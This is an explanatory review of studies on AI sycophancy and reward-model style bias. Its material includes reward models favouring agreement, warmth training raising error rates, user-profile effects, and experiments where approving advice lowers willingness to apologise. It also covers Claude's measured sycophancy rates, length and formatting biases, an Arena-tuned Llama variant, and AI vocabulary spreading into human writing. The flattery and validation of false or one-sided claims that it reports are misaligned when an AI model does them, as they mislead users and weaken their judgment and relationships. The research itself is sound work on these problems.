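Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The answers generated to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

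The researchers then used a separate model to generate N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N selection, and a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had scored higher. The sign of the gap thus predicted the direction of the change, even though the researchers had measured the gap on a different model's answers.

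So the scores favoured correction on most prompts. Optimisation makes a model more sycophantic on some prompts and less on others, and the overall effect depends on the balance between them. In the one pair of models compared, the version with preference training was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the version without it.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The three reward models are public and have at most about 7 billion parameters, while companies often use much larger private ones. The instruction to support the user may also have produced more encouraging prose, so part of the gap could come from reward models scoring that style higher (a later section covers their bias toward length and formatting). And the theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

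Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example, the right penalty is 0.5, which cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 30%. They haven't tested it in training. The correction would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a user only hints at a view or an answer endorses it by leaving something out.

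### A bias that takes no side

Shapira and colleagues stress that this bias follows the user's stance rather than favouring one side of a debate. Raters can favour agreement with a user who thinks rent control works and also with one who thinks it doesn't. A developer therefore can't remove the bias by balancing the training data between the two sides, because balanced data can still train a model to agree with users.

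Raters may reward agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts with a thumbs up or down, so if the conjecture is right, they may reward agreement more than independent raters would. The 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena, where people also vote on answers to their own prompts, fits the conjecture. But the support is weak, because the overall gap there is smaller than in HH-RLHF.

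Adding more raters wouldn't necessarily help, since averaging their ratings doesn't remove a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could be another source of shared bias, though they have no data yet on whether this happens.

Another option is to replace human raters with rules or AI judges, which Shapira and colleagues believe their analysis supports. However, an AI judge can have the same bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

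They then trained a small Llama model with criteria for 20 such values, and separately with criteria that favoured the opposite of each. After 10 training steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained for the opposites. The difference grew at every reported checkpoint, reaching almost 3 points after 1,000 steps (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can produce sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

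### Training a model to be warm

A model can also learn to agree without any reward for agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote assistants' answers from real conversations in a warmer style, then trained five models, including a 2024 version of GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers. The instructions for the rewriting, printed in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend while keeping every fact the same.

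The warm models nevertheless made more factual mistakes. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate the average increase at 7.4 points, though their abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these task averages. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. When the user expressed sadness, the difference was 11.9 points.

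Sycophancy explains only part of this, because most of the extra errors appeared even when the user had stated no belief to agree with. The warmth itself seems to be responsible, because when the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points.

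Four of the five warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A developer who relied on such tests would see no problem, much as OpenAI saw none in April 2025.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and avoiding contradiction go together in human writing, so a model that learns one picks up some of the other. They note that OpenAI trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, and that Anthropic wants its models to have a warm relationship with users. If they are right about this link, companies that each aim for warmth could push their models toward agreement without copying one another, and competition between them wouldn't cancel the shared bias.

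### How developers and researchers measure sycophancy now

Developers now check for sycophancy before release. OpenAI promised to do so after the rollback, and Anthropic lists it among the subjects of the alignment assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report on capabilities and safety published with the model). Counting how often a model agrees is not enough to measure sycophancy, because a model should agree with a user who is right.

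Bhattacharjee and colleagues deal with this by labelling the user's claim first. Their test set has 3,298 messages from invented users, with claims ranging from false ones to personal experiences that nobody could verify. The model writes one reply, and a grader, which is also a language model, places it on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

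In tests of 14 models from five developers, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so users of different assistants are exposed to very different amounts of sycophancy. The less sycophantic models reduce the average effect across the population, but they don't reverse it, which would take a model that disagreed with users who were right.

The models responded more similarly to information about the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The people were invented and the messages were written to provoke agreement, so the figures don't show how often this agreement happens in ordinary use. But they suggest that the personalisation OpenAI promised in 2025 could bring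 back some of the agreement it had just removed.

The rate also depends heavily on whether the user seems open to disagreement. Without a profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time on average when the user seemed closed to it and 14% when the user seemed open. A developer who tested only with open-minded users would therefore report less than half the rate that closed-minded users encounter.

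## Advice on personal conflicts and what people do with it

People who ask an assistant about a quarrel usually give only their own side of it. An assistant that agrees too readily will tell them they were right, whatever the other person's side might be. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models approve of what users have done and tested how that approval affects people.

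### How often models approve of what users did

The researchers gave 11 models three collections of text and counted how often the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The models came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

| Collection | Size | Models approve | Humans approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for personal advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
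| Reddit posts whose author the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful acts | 6,560 | 47% | no comparison |

According to the abstract, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is a difference in percentage points. In the main text, the gap on the advice questions is 48 points above the human baseline of 39%, so the models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as the humans. Reading the abstract's figure as a ratio would put the models at only about 58% on those questions.

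Both percentages leave out most of the replies. Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, because human checkers couldn't reliably tell implied approval from neutrality. For the typical model, that left 885 replies out of 3,027. When all replies are counted, the models clearly approved in about 25% of cases and the humans in about 12%. The models still approved twice as often, but the gap is 13 points instead of 48.

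Assistants seem to share this lean. On the main measure, all 11 models approved far more often than the human advisers, with rates from 77% to 94%. When every reply is counted, nine of the 11 were still clearly above the human rate, and the two exceptions were small models.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence of a lean toward the poster than it looks. It comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a dispute and the community votes on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the community ruled against the poster, so the human approval rate is 0%. A model that chose its verdict by coin toss would approve in half of these cases, about as often as the real models did. Showing a lean would also require knowing how often the models condemn posters whom the community cleared.

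The harmful acts included forging a supervisor's signature and lying about having sent documents. The models differed much more on these acts, with approval rates from 22% to 71%, so when an act is plainly bad, the strength of the lean depends a good deal on the model.

### Are strangers the right comparison?

The human replies came mostly from strangers online, but people might normally ask a friend for advice. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepts that the study's experiments show cause and effect but questions the use of these replies as a baseline. Meng writes that highly rated comments may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, and that humans are likely to be sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

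In their response to Meng's letter, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as neutral. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They say it is an open question whether close friends would differ more or less from the models.

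Their baseline is reasonable for judging whether an assistant is as neutral as it appears. A population-level shift, though, depends on what advice people would otherwise have received. If a friend would also have taken their side, the assistant changes little. Few people take their quarrels to a panel of strangers, so the 48-point gap may overstate the difference that assistants make.

### What approval does to someone in a quarrel

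The second part of the study consists of three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. The researchers preregistered all three, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man tells his family about his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply that either approved of their imagined actions or told them they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

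Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table shows the average rating in the approving condition minus the average in the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
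| Vignettes, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Vignettes, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

The points are easier to interpret than the percentages, which depend on how the scale is numbered. If the same seven answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the 25% in the live chats would become about a third.

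The live chats are a better guide to ordinary use than the vignettes, and their effects are between a third and two-thirds as large. Someone reading about an imaginary dispute knows only what one paragraph says, so a confident verdict has a lot of influence. People have memories and opinions about their own quarrels that a chatbot can't change as easily. Even so, half a point on a seven-point scale is a substantial effect for one conversation.

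In the second vignette experiment, participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it affected their judgment of the dispute about as much as when they believed a person had written it. A warm, informal tone made no clear difference to their judgments either. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its approval. This is worrying because participants often described the approving models as fair or honest.

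The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may partly explain the effect, though the researchers didn't vary it separately.

People preferred the approving model. In the live chats, they rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, rated its answers as better, and trusted it more. This preference could feed back into training, as the GPT-4o update showed.

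### Approval compared with disapproval

The experiments don't show what sycophancy does compared with having no advice, because every participant got a reply and no reply was neutral. In the live chats, willingness to repair averaged about 4.7 after disapproving replies and 4.2 after approving ones. Suppose people who discussed their conflict with nobody would have scored 4.5, an invented figure. Approval would then account for 0.3 points of the difference and disapproval for the other 0.2. If the score without advice were different, either approval or disapproval could account for nearly all of the difference.

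Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing neutral condition. They found that people often read neutral replies as implied approval, which is a good reason for leaving the condition out, but the problem remains. The disapproving model also wasn't an example of good advice. The researchers deliberately chose mild, ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving someone out of a party, in which either side could have a reasonable case. A model instructed to find the user's behaviour unacceptable would sometimes be as unfair to the user as the approving model was to the other person.

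*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that partly checks this finding. It compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in 1,099 people who discussed a conflict once. The sycophantic model didn't increase the blame they placed on the other person or make them less likely to take that person's perspective. Cheng and Lee also worked on this experiment, so the result doesn't come from a rival team.

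The result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because people can blame the other person and still be willing to apologise. But the result makes it more plausible that part of the original effect came from the disapproving model.

The main outcomes are also intentions rather than behaviour. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants in the vignette experiments wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. But the recipients were imaginary, so participants could apologise without hurting their pride. In the live study, the conflicts were real but already in the past, and the researchers didn't check whether participants later contacted the other person.

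### Why agreeing with both sides doesn't cancel out

Suppose Anna and Ben have quarrelled and each asks an assistant who was to blame. If the assistant agrees with both, each blames the other more. These opposite shifts cancel out, as the effects of a user-relative bias often do.

However, the assistant has made both of them less willing to apologise, while pushing them in opposite directions on the question they asked. If this happens in many quarrels, the average willingness to apologise falls, even though no assistant has taken a side.

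For example, suppose that each person in a quarrel has a 50% chance of apologising, independently of the other. At least one of them apologises in 75% of quarrels. If approval lowers each person's chance to 45%, the share falls to about 70%, so the share of quarrels with no apology rises from 25% to 30%. If only one of the two consults an assistant, it rises to 27.5%. (All these figures are invented.)

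The experiments involved only one party to each conflict, which could weaken the argument. They don't show how often both sides consult an assistant or what happens when they meet afterwards. A frank reply from the other person might undo some of the effect of the assistant's approval. However, an apology from one person often prompts one from the other, which would make the effect larger than in the example.

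A drop in apologies is also not always harmful. Some people apologise for things that weren't their fault, and an assistant that tells them so helps them. The shift is harmful only if people had been apologising about the right amount or too little. In the vignettes, a community had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so the missing apologies were probably due, but nobody established who was right in the live chats.

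### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied repeated use. They recruited 1,400 US adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be acting unwisely, so agreement could do some harm.

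All three assistants ran on the same 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model tended to affirm users even when not told to, so the researchers added a second step to remove affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies. The main results compare the sycophantic assistant with this neutral one, so they are better evidence about the effect of agreement itself than a comparison with disapproval would be.

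| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 | Yes |
| Extent to which participants felt better understood by people than by AI | 0.13 points against 0.56 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | d = −0.08 | No |
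| Intellectual humility | d = 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | d = 0.06 | No |
| Time spent with other people | d = −0.03 | No |

The points are on seven-point scales, and d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. The effects on social satisfaction and on the preference for advice from friends and family were both about 0.2 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

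Only one of the trial's four primary outcomes changed, the preference for advice from people over advice from AI. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and a modest result on one of so many outcomes needs to be replicated. Participants who used the agreeable assistant ended the trial no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, and the groups' emotional well-being didn't differ. So the trial gives little support to the idea that weeks of agreement make people generally more arrogant or withdrawn.

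The data from the group without AI don't show whether the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the researchers tracked satisfaction and the preference for AI advice through weekly surveys, and that group filled in only the first and last surveys.

Friends and relatives are most likely to offset the bias of an assistant that has taken someone's side, but they can do so only if that person still talks to them. In a one-conversation experiment with 592 people, those who had used the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). In the separate three-week trial, participants spent as much time with other people as before, but that doesn't show whether they discussed the same problems with them.

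Ibrahim and colleagues think these small effects could add up to meaningful consequences across hundreds of millions of users. The effects point in a consistent enough direction to make this possible, but the three-week trial was too short to show whether they grow, level off or disappear once the novelty wears off. The assistants in the trial also had no memory of earlier conversations, so products with memory might have stronger effects.

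Users may not choose a franker assistant if one is available. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. About 55% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, but they tended to say that it understood them best.

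### Do people follow the advice?

The main result of a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, is its title, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked with an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships, and afterwards reported following its advice.

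Asking people whether they followed advice comes closer to measuring real uptake than asking what they intend to do, but it still relies on self-report. It can also overstate the advice's effect, particularly when the adviser is sycophantic. If someone has already decided to confront a colleague and the assistant calls this a good idea, they will count as following the advice when they do what they had planned. If 80% of users follow a recommendation but 70% of all users would have done the same thing without it, the assistant has changed only 10% of the decisions.

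Approval may still make people more likely to carry out a plan they had doubts about. In the three-week trial, participants reported stronger intentions to act on advice from the sycophantic assistant than from the neutral one. The lack of improvement in well-being is harder to interpret. The advice might have been useless, good and bad advice might have cancelled out, or the advice might have helped with a particular problem without making people happier overall.

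However, *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were bad. This resistance offsets some of the effect of biased advice, but it probably works less well against sycophancy, since a fluent model can give plausible reasons for almost anything the user has done.

### How often this happens in real conversations

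Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how often Claude flatters people in everyday use, which experiments can't show. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, users asked for personal guidance, meaning advice about what they should do rather than general information.

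A classifier, itself a Claude model, labelled 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, but a 25% rate means they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones, or roughly 1,100 conversations in the whole sample. In typical examples, the assistant agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or saw romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because the user hoped to find it.

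These rates are much lower than the 87% and 51% in the study by Cheng and colleagues, but the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic counted excessive agreement in ordinary conversations with its own recent models. Cheng and colleagues counted approval of any kind on the advice questions, and chose Reddit posts where the author was in the wrong.

If a quarter of relationship conversations are sycophantic, and each one lowers willingness to repair by the 0.49 points seen in the live chats, the average drop across all relationship conversations is about 0.12 points. The true figure is probably smaller, because this estimate assumes the user would otherwise have met with disapproval. The estimate also covers only people who ask an assistant. Cheng and colleagues cite the *Singles in America* survey, in which nearly half of Americans under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice,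 but it covers single people and may not represent the whole age group.

Users push back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. People who most want to hear that they were right are therefore more likely to hear it, though people may also push back more in conversations that were already going badly.

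Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship conversations for training its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and less often on other subjects too. The company says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many other things changed between the two models.

The comparison comes from a stress test, so it doesn't show that the 25% rate in everyday conversations has halved. Anthropic had the new model continue conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. This is a hard test, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently already said. But if Opus 4.6 was one of those earlier versions, the test was biased against it, because some of the conversations would have been chosen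 for its own sycophantic replies.

Anthropic also used its own models as judges, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 grading the conversations and another copy of Claude scoring the answers in the new training. Staff checked a small number of the grades by hand. A judge that applies the same standard of tact as the assistant may miss the same excessive kindness in every version, so the measured rate could fall without users getting franker answers. Outside researchers could test this by having people, or models from several other companies, grade the same conversations, though privacy would limit which ones Anthropic could share.

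## Long, list-filled and jargon-heavy answers, and their spread into human writing

An assistant that overuses bullet points does so for nearly everyone, so style is a good example of a bias with a fixed direction. The direction of sycophancy, by contrast, depends on the user. Stylistic bias is also unusually easy to trace, because researchers have studied it in training data, in reward models and in the public's language.

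### Paired answers that differ in one feature

A rater who chooses the longer of two answers may like its length or the extra information. To separate these two reasons, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that other side effects of machine rewriting would appear in both.

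Four open reward models scored the answers, and three people judged each pair. The table shows how often each group preferred the answer with more of the feature.

| Feature | Reward models | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

On average across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human judgments, since the reported agreement figures imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs.

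The reward models scored jargon-heavy answers higher slightly less than half the time, so they were close to neutral about jargon, which people disliked. Both the models and people favoured structure, so the list-filled style of many assistants may be roughly what raters wanted.

The rewrites sometimes changed more than the feature being tested. The example given for length turned "strengthens muscles" into "muscular fortification through resistance training", which also adds jargon. Some people who rejected the longer answers may have been objecting to the wording rather than the length. The questions were also single English prompts, and the researchers themselves judged the pairs for vagueness.

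### How a mild lean in the data becomes a stronger one

All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from it. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

The apparently large exaggeration, from 65.5% to 89.5%, comes partly from how the researchers counted. They recorded which answer scored higher, but not by how much. Suppose a reward model correctly learns that raters choose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. In the usual formulation, it then scores structured answers about 0.64 higher. That gap is modest, but it means that between two answers with the same content, the structured one scores higher every time.

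Even a small bias towards lists matters in training, because a model can earn the bonus for them on almost every question without making a better argument. Strong optimisation can then increase the bias further, as it can with sycophancy.

Reward models seem to infer from the training data a preference for jargon that people don't have. People chose jargon-laden answers slightly more often than not in the training examples but rejected them in the paired test. In ordinary data, jargon probably accompanies qualities raters value, such as detail or expertise, and a reward model can attribute some of the raters' approval to the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues add that people may notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two answers. Across the five features, the average correlation between the feature and the choice was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

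The researchers also tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models further on the edited pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a standard test of reward models hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.7 and 17 percentage points respectively. On length, the models went from choosing the longer answer 60% of the time to about 45%, more than halfway to the human figure, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. The repair removed much of the systematic error on length without making the models noticeably better at picking the answer people preferred in a particular pair. On structure and sycophancy,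 where the models hadn't leaned further than people before the repair, disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points, though this too could be chance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train an assistant with the repaired reward models, so the effect on finished answers is unknown.

### Length in rankings and in finished assistants

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, found that the length of an answer correlated with raters' preferences in the data developers used for training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reported that a model in the OLMo family, whose developer publishes its training data, wrote substantially longer answers after a round of preference training than just before it.

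*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users, using a language model to label which answer showed more of each trait. The share of votes for the answer with more structured formatting was 17 points higher than the share for the answer with less. The gap was 16 points for verbosity and 11 for factual correctness.

These voters preferred longer answers, while the judges in the paired test preferred shorter ones. The two results are compatible if people like the extra content that usually comes with length but dislike padding. A reward model trained only on ordinary pairs can't easily separate the two. The preference also depends on the task. Voters favoured longer answers for song lyrics and CVs, but concise ones for professional emails.

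Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't help. In a second dataset, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured verbosity by 38 points, compared with 37 for ordinary raters and 30 to 32 for experts.

The people who run model rankings now correct for style. Chatbot Arena has introduced controls for formatting and sentiment, and AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as judge, has a length-controlled version. These corrections estimate how much of a model's success comes from style and remove that part from its ranking. They can overcorrect, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

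Without a correction for style, developers have a motive to use whatever style wins votes. In spring 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared its answers with those of the public version and found that the Arena version was more verbose on almost every prompt. It was also more enthusiastic and used more bold text.

Developers also differ in how wordy they make their assistants. Findeis and colleagues gave six models 500 prompts and compared each with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more verbose by 70 points on the same kind of scale, Mistral Medium 3.1 by 68 and Grok 4 by 61, while Claude Sonnet 4 was about as verbose as GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less verbose than GPT-4o by 21 points and used much less bold and italic text, so OpenAI seems to have partly reversed the lean toward long, heavily formatted answers in one generation. Newer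 models have replaced all of these, and a comparison with GPT-4o can't show whether any of them writes more than a person would.

### What length does to readers

The length of an answer seems to affect how much people believe it. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

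That finding is compatible with the preference for shorter answers in the paired test, because those judges saw both versions side by side and could easily spot the padding. Someone using an assistant normally sees only one answer and may take its length as a sign of care.

When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The next section covers how explanations convey uncertainty.

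Confidence in an answer is only one part of accepting it, and nobody seems to have measured whether long answers have made the public more credulous. The best population data on style are about word use.

### Counting excess words in scientific papers

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths in the COVID pandemic. They took 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and measured the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word. They predicted the word's share in 2024 by extending its trend from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and counted anything above that prediction as excess.

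"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If AI caused all of that increase, a model must have processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts.

Combining words raises this minimum, because different AI-edited abstracts contain different telltale words. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. The researchers therefore put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%.

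This change in vocabulary was unusual in both size and kind. Kobak and colleagues found 454 excess words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. Nearly all the 2024 words were matters of style, and most were verbs, whereas the pandemic words were nearly all about subject matter, such as "remdesivir".

A later study by two of the same researchers arrives at much higher figures. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that a simple excess misses AI-edited papers that would have contained the word anyway. Let β be the share of papers written with some AI help, p the share of human-written papers that contain a marker word, and m the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it. The share of all papers containing the word is then

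q = (1−β)p + βm

which gives β = (q−p)/(m−p). Nobody knows m, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (q−p)/(1−p). In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The simple excess is 17 points, while the corrected minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

The researchers then chose sets of words so broad that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one, which brings m close to 1 and the minimum close to the true value. They estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 in a collection of 1.2 million open-access papers had AI help.

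These figures count a paper in full even if AI edited only one paragraph. They also depend on extending a pre-2023 trend by three years. The estimate is too high if scientists have started using the marker words in their own writing, and too low if they have started avoiding them. In a publisher's survey, over 70% of researchers reported using AI for writing, which suggests that the estimate is roughly right.

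The change shifted the average and also narrowed the gap between groups of papers. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used the marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups were almost level. This shift was measured across published writing as a whole, and it is partly benign, because AI editing helps authors who would otherwise struggle with English.

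### Pasted words and adopted words

A scientist who lets an assistant polish an abstract may publish the word "underscores" without ever having used it before. Such edits make the word more common in abstracts even if scientists' own vocabulary hasn't changed. Kobak and colleagues say their method can't distinguish this from people adopting the words in their own writing, though they expect that effect to be much smaller and slower.

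Speech offers a way to tell them apart, because people can't paste text into a live conversation. An early study, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found the first signs of AI-style words in talks at machine-learning conferences. But speakers often write such talks in advance, perhaps with an assistant's help.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They used software to select about 825,000 episodes that sounded like unscripted conversation between at least two people. To find the words ChatGPT favours, they had GPT models edit human texts and recorded which words became more common.

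They then estimated how often people would have said words like "delve" without ChatGPT. For each word ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from words it neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that their combined usage matched the favoured word's usage before the launch. The estimated effect is the gap between the favoured word and its comparison after the launch.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was about 44% above the comparison, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. It was about 30% above the comparison in education and business podcasts, though the education result was less certain. There was little sign of an effect in a sample of all kinds of podcast, where use was only 9% higher, and in sports podcasts it was slightly lower. The effect was therefore strongest among people likely to use ChatGPT or read text written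 with it.

The change affected other words besides "delve". Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common after its launch and 8 became less common. Repeating the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the real launch showed no such rise. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT merely picked up words that were already becoming fashionable.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest this happened because the public had learned to recognise the word as a mark of AI and because OpenAI's newer models used it less. If so, both users and the developer offset the bias. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed above their comparisons.

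A researcher who compared only 2022 with 2026 would conclude that ChatGPT had made people say "delve" less, and would miss an earlier rise that lasted well over a year. The same could happen with any bias that people eventually notice.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several objects, the chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

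The experiment shows that people can pick up an assistant's words without meaning to. The effect is about as large as the one people have on each other in conversation, so a chatbot differs in this respect only in the number of people it talks to. The test came only minutes later, so it can't show how long people keep using the words.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which also studied unscripted spoken English, leaves open whether the rise in AI-associated words comes from people using the tools or from a change in their own language.

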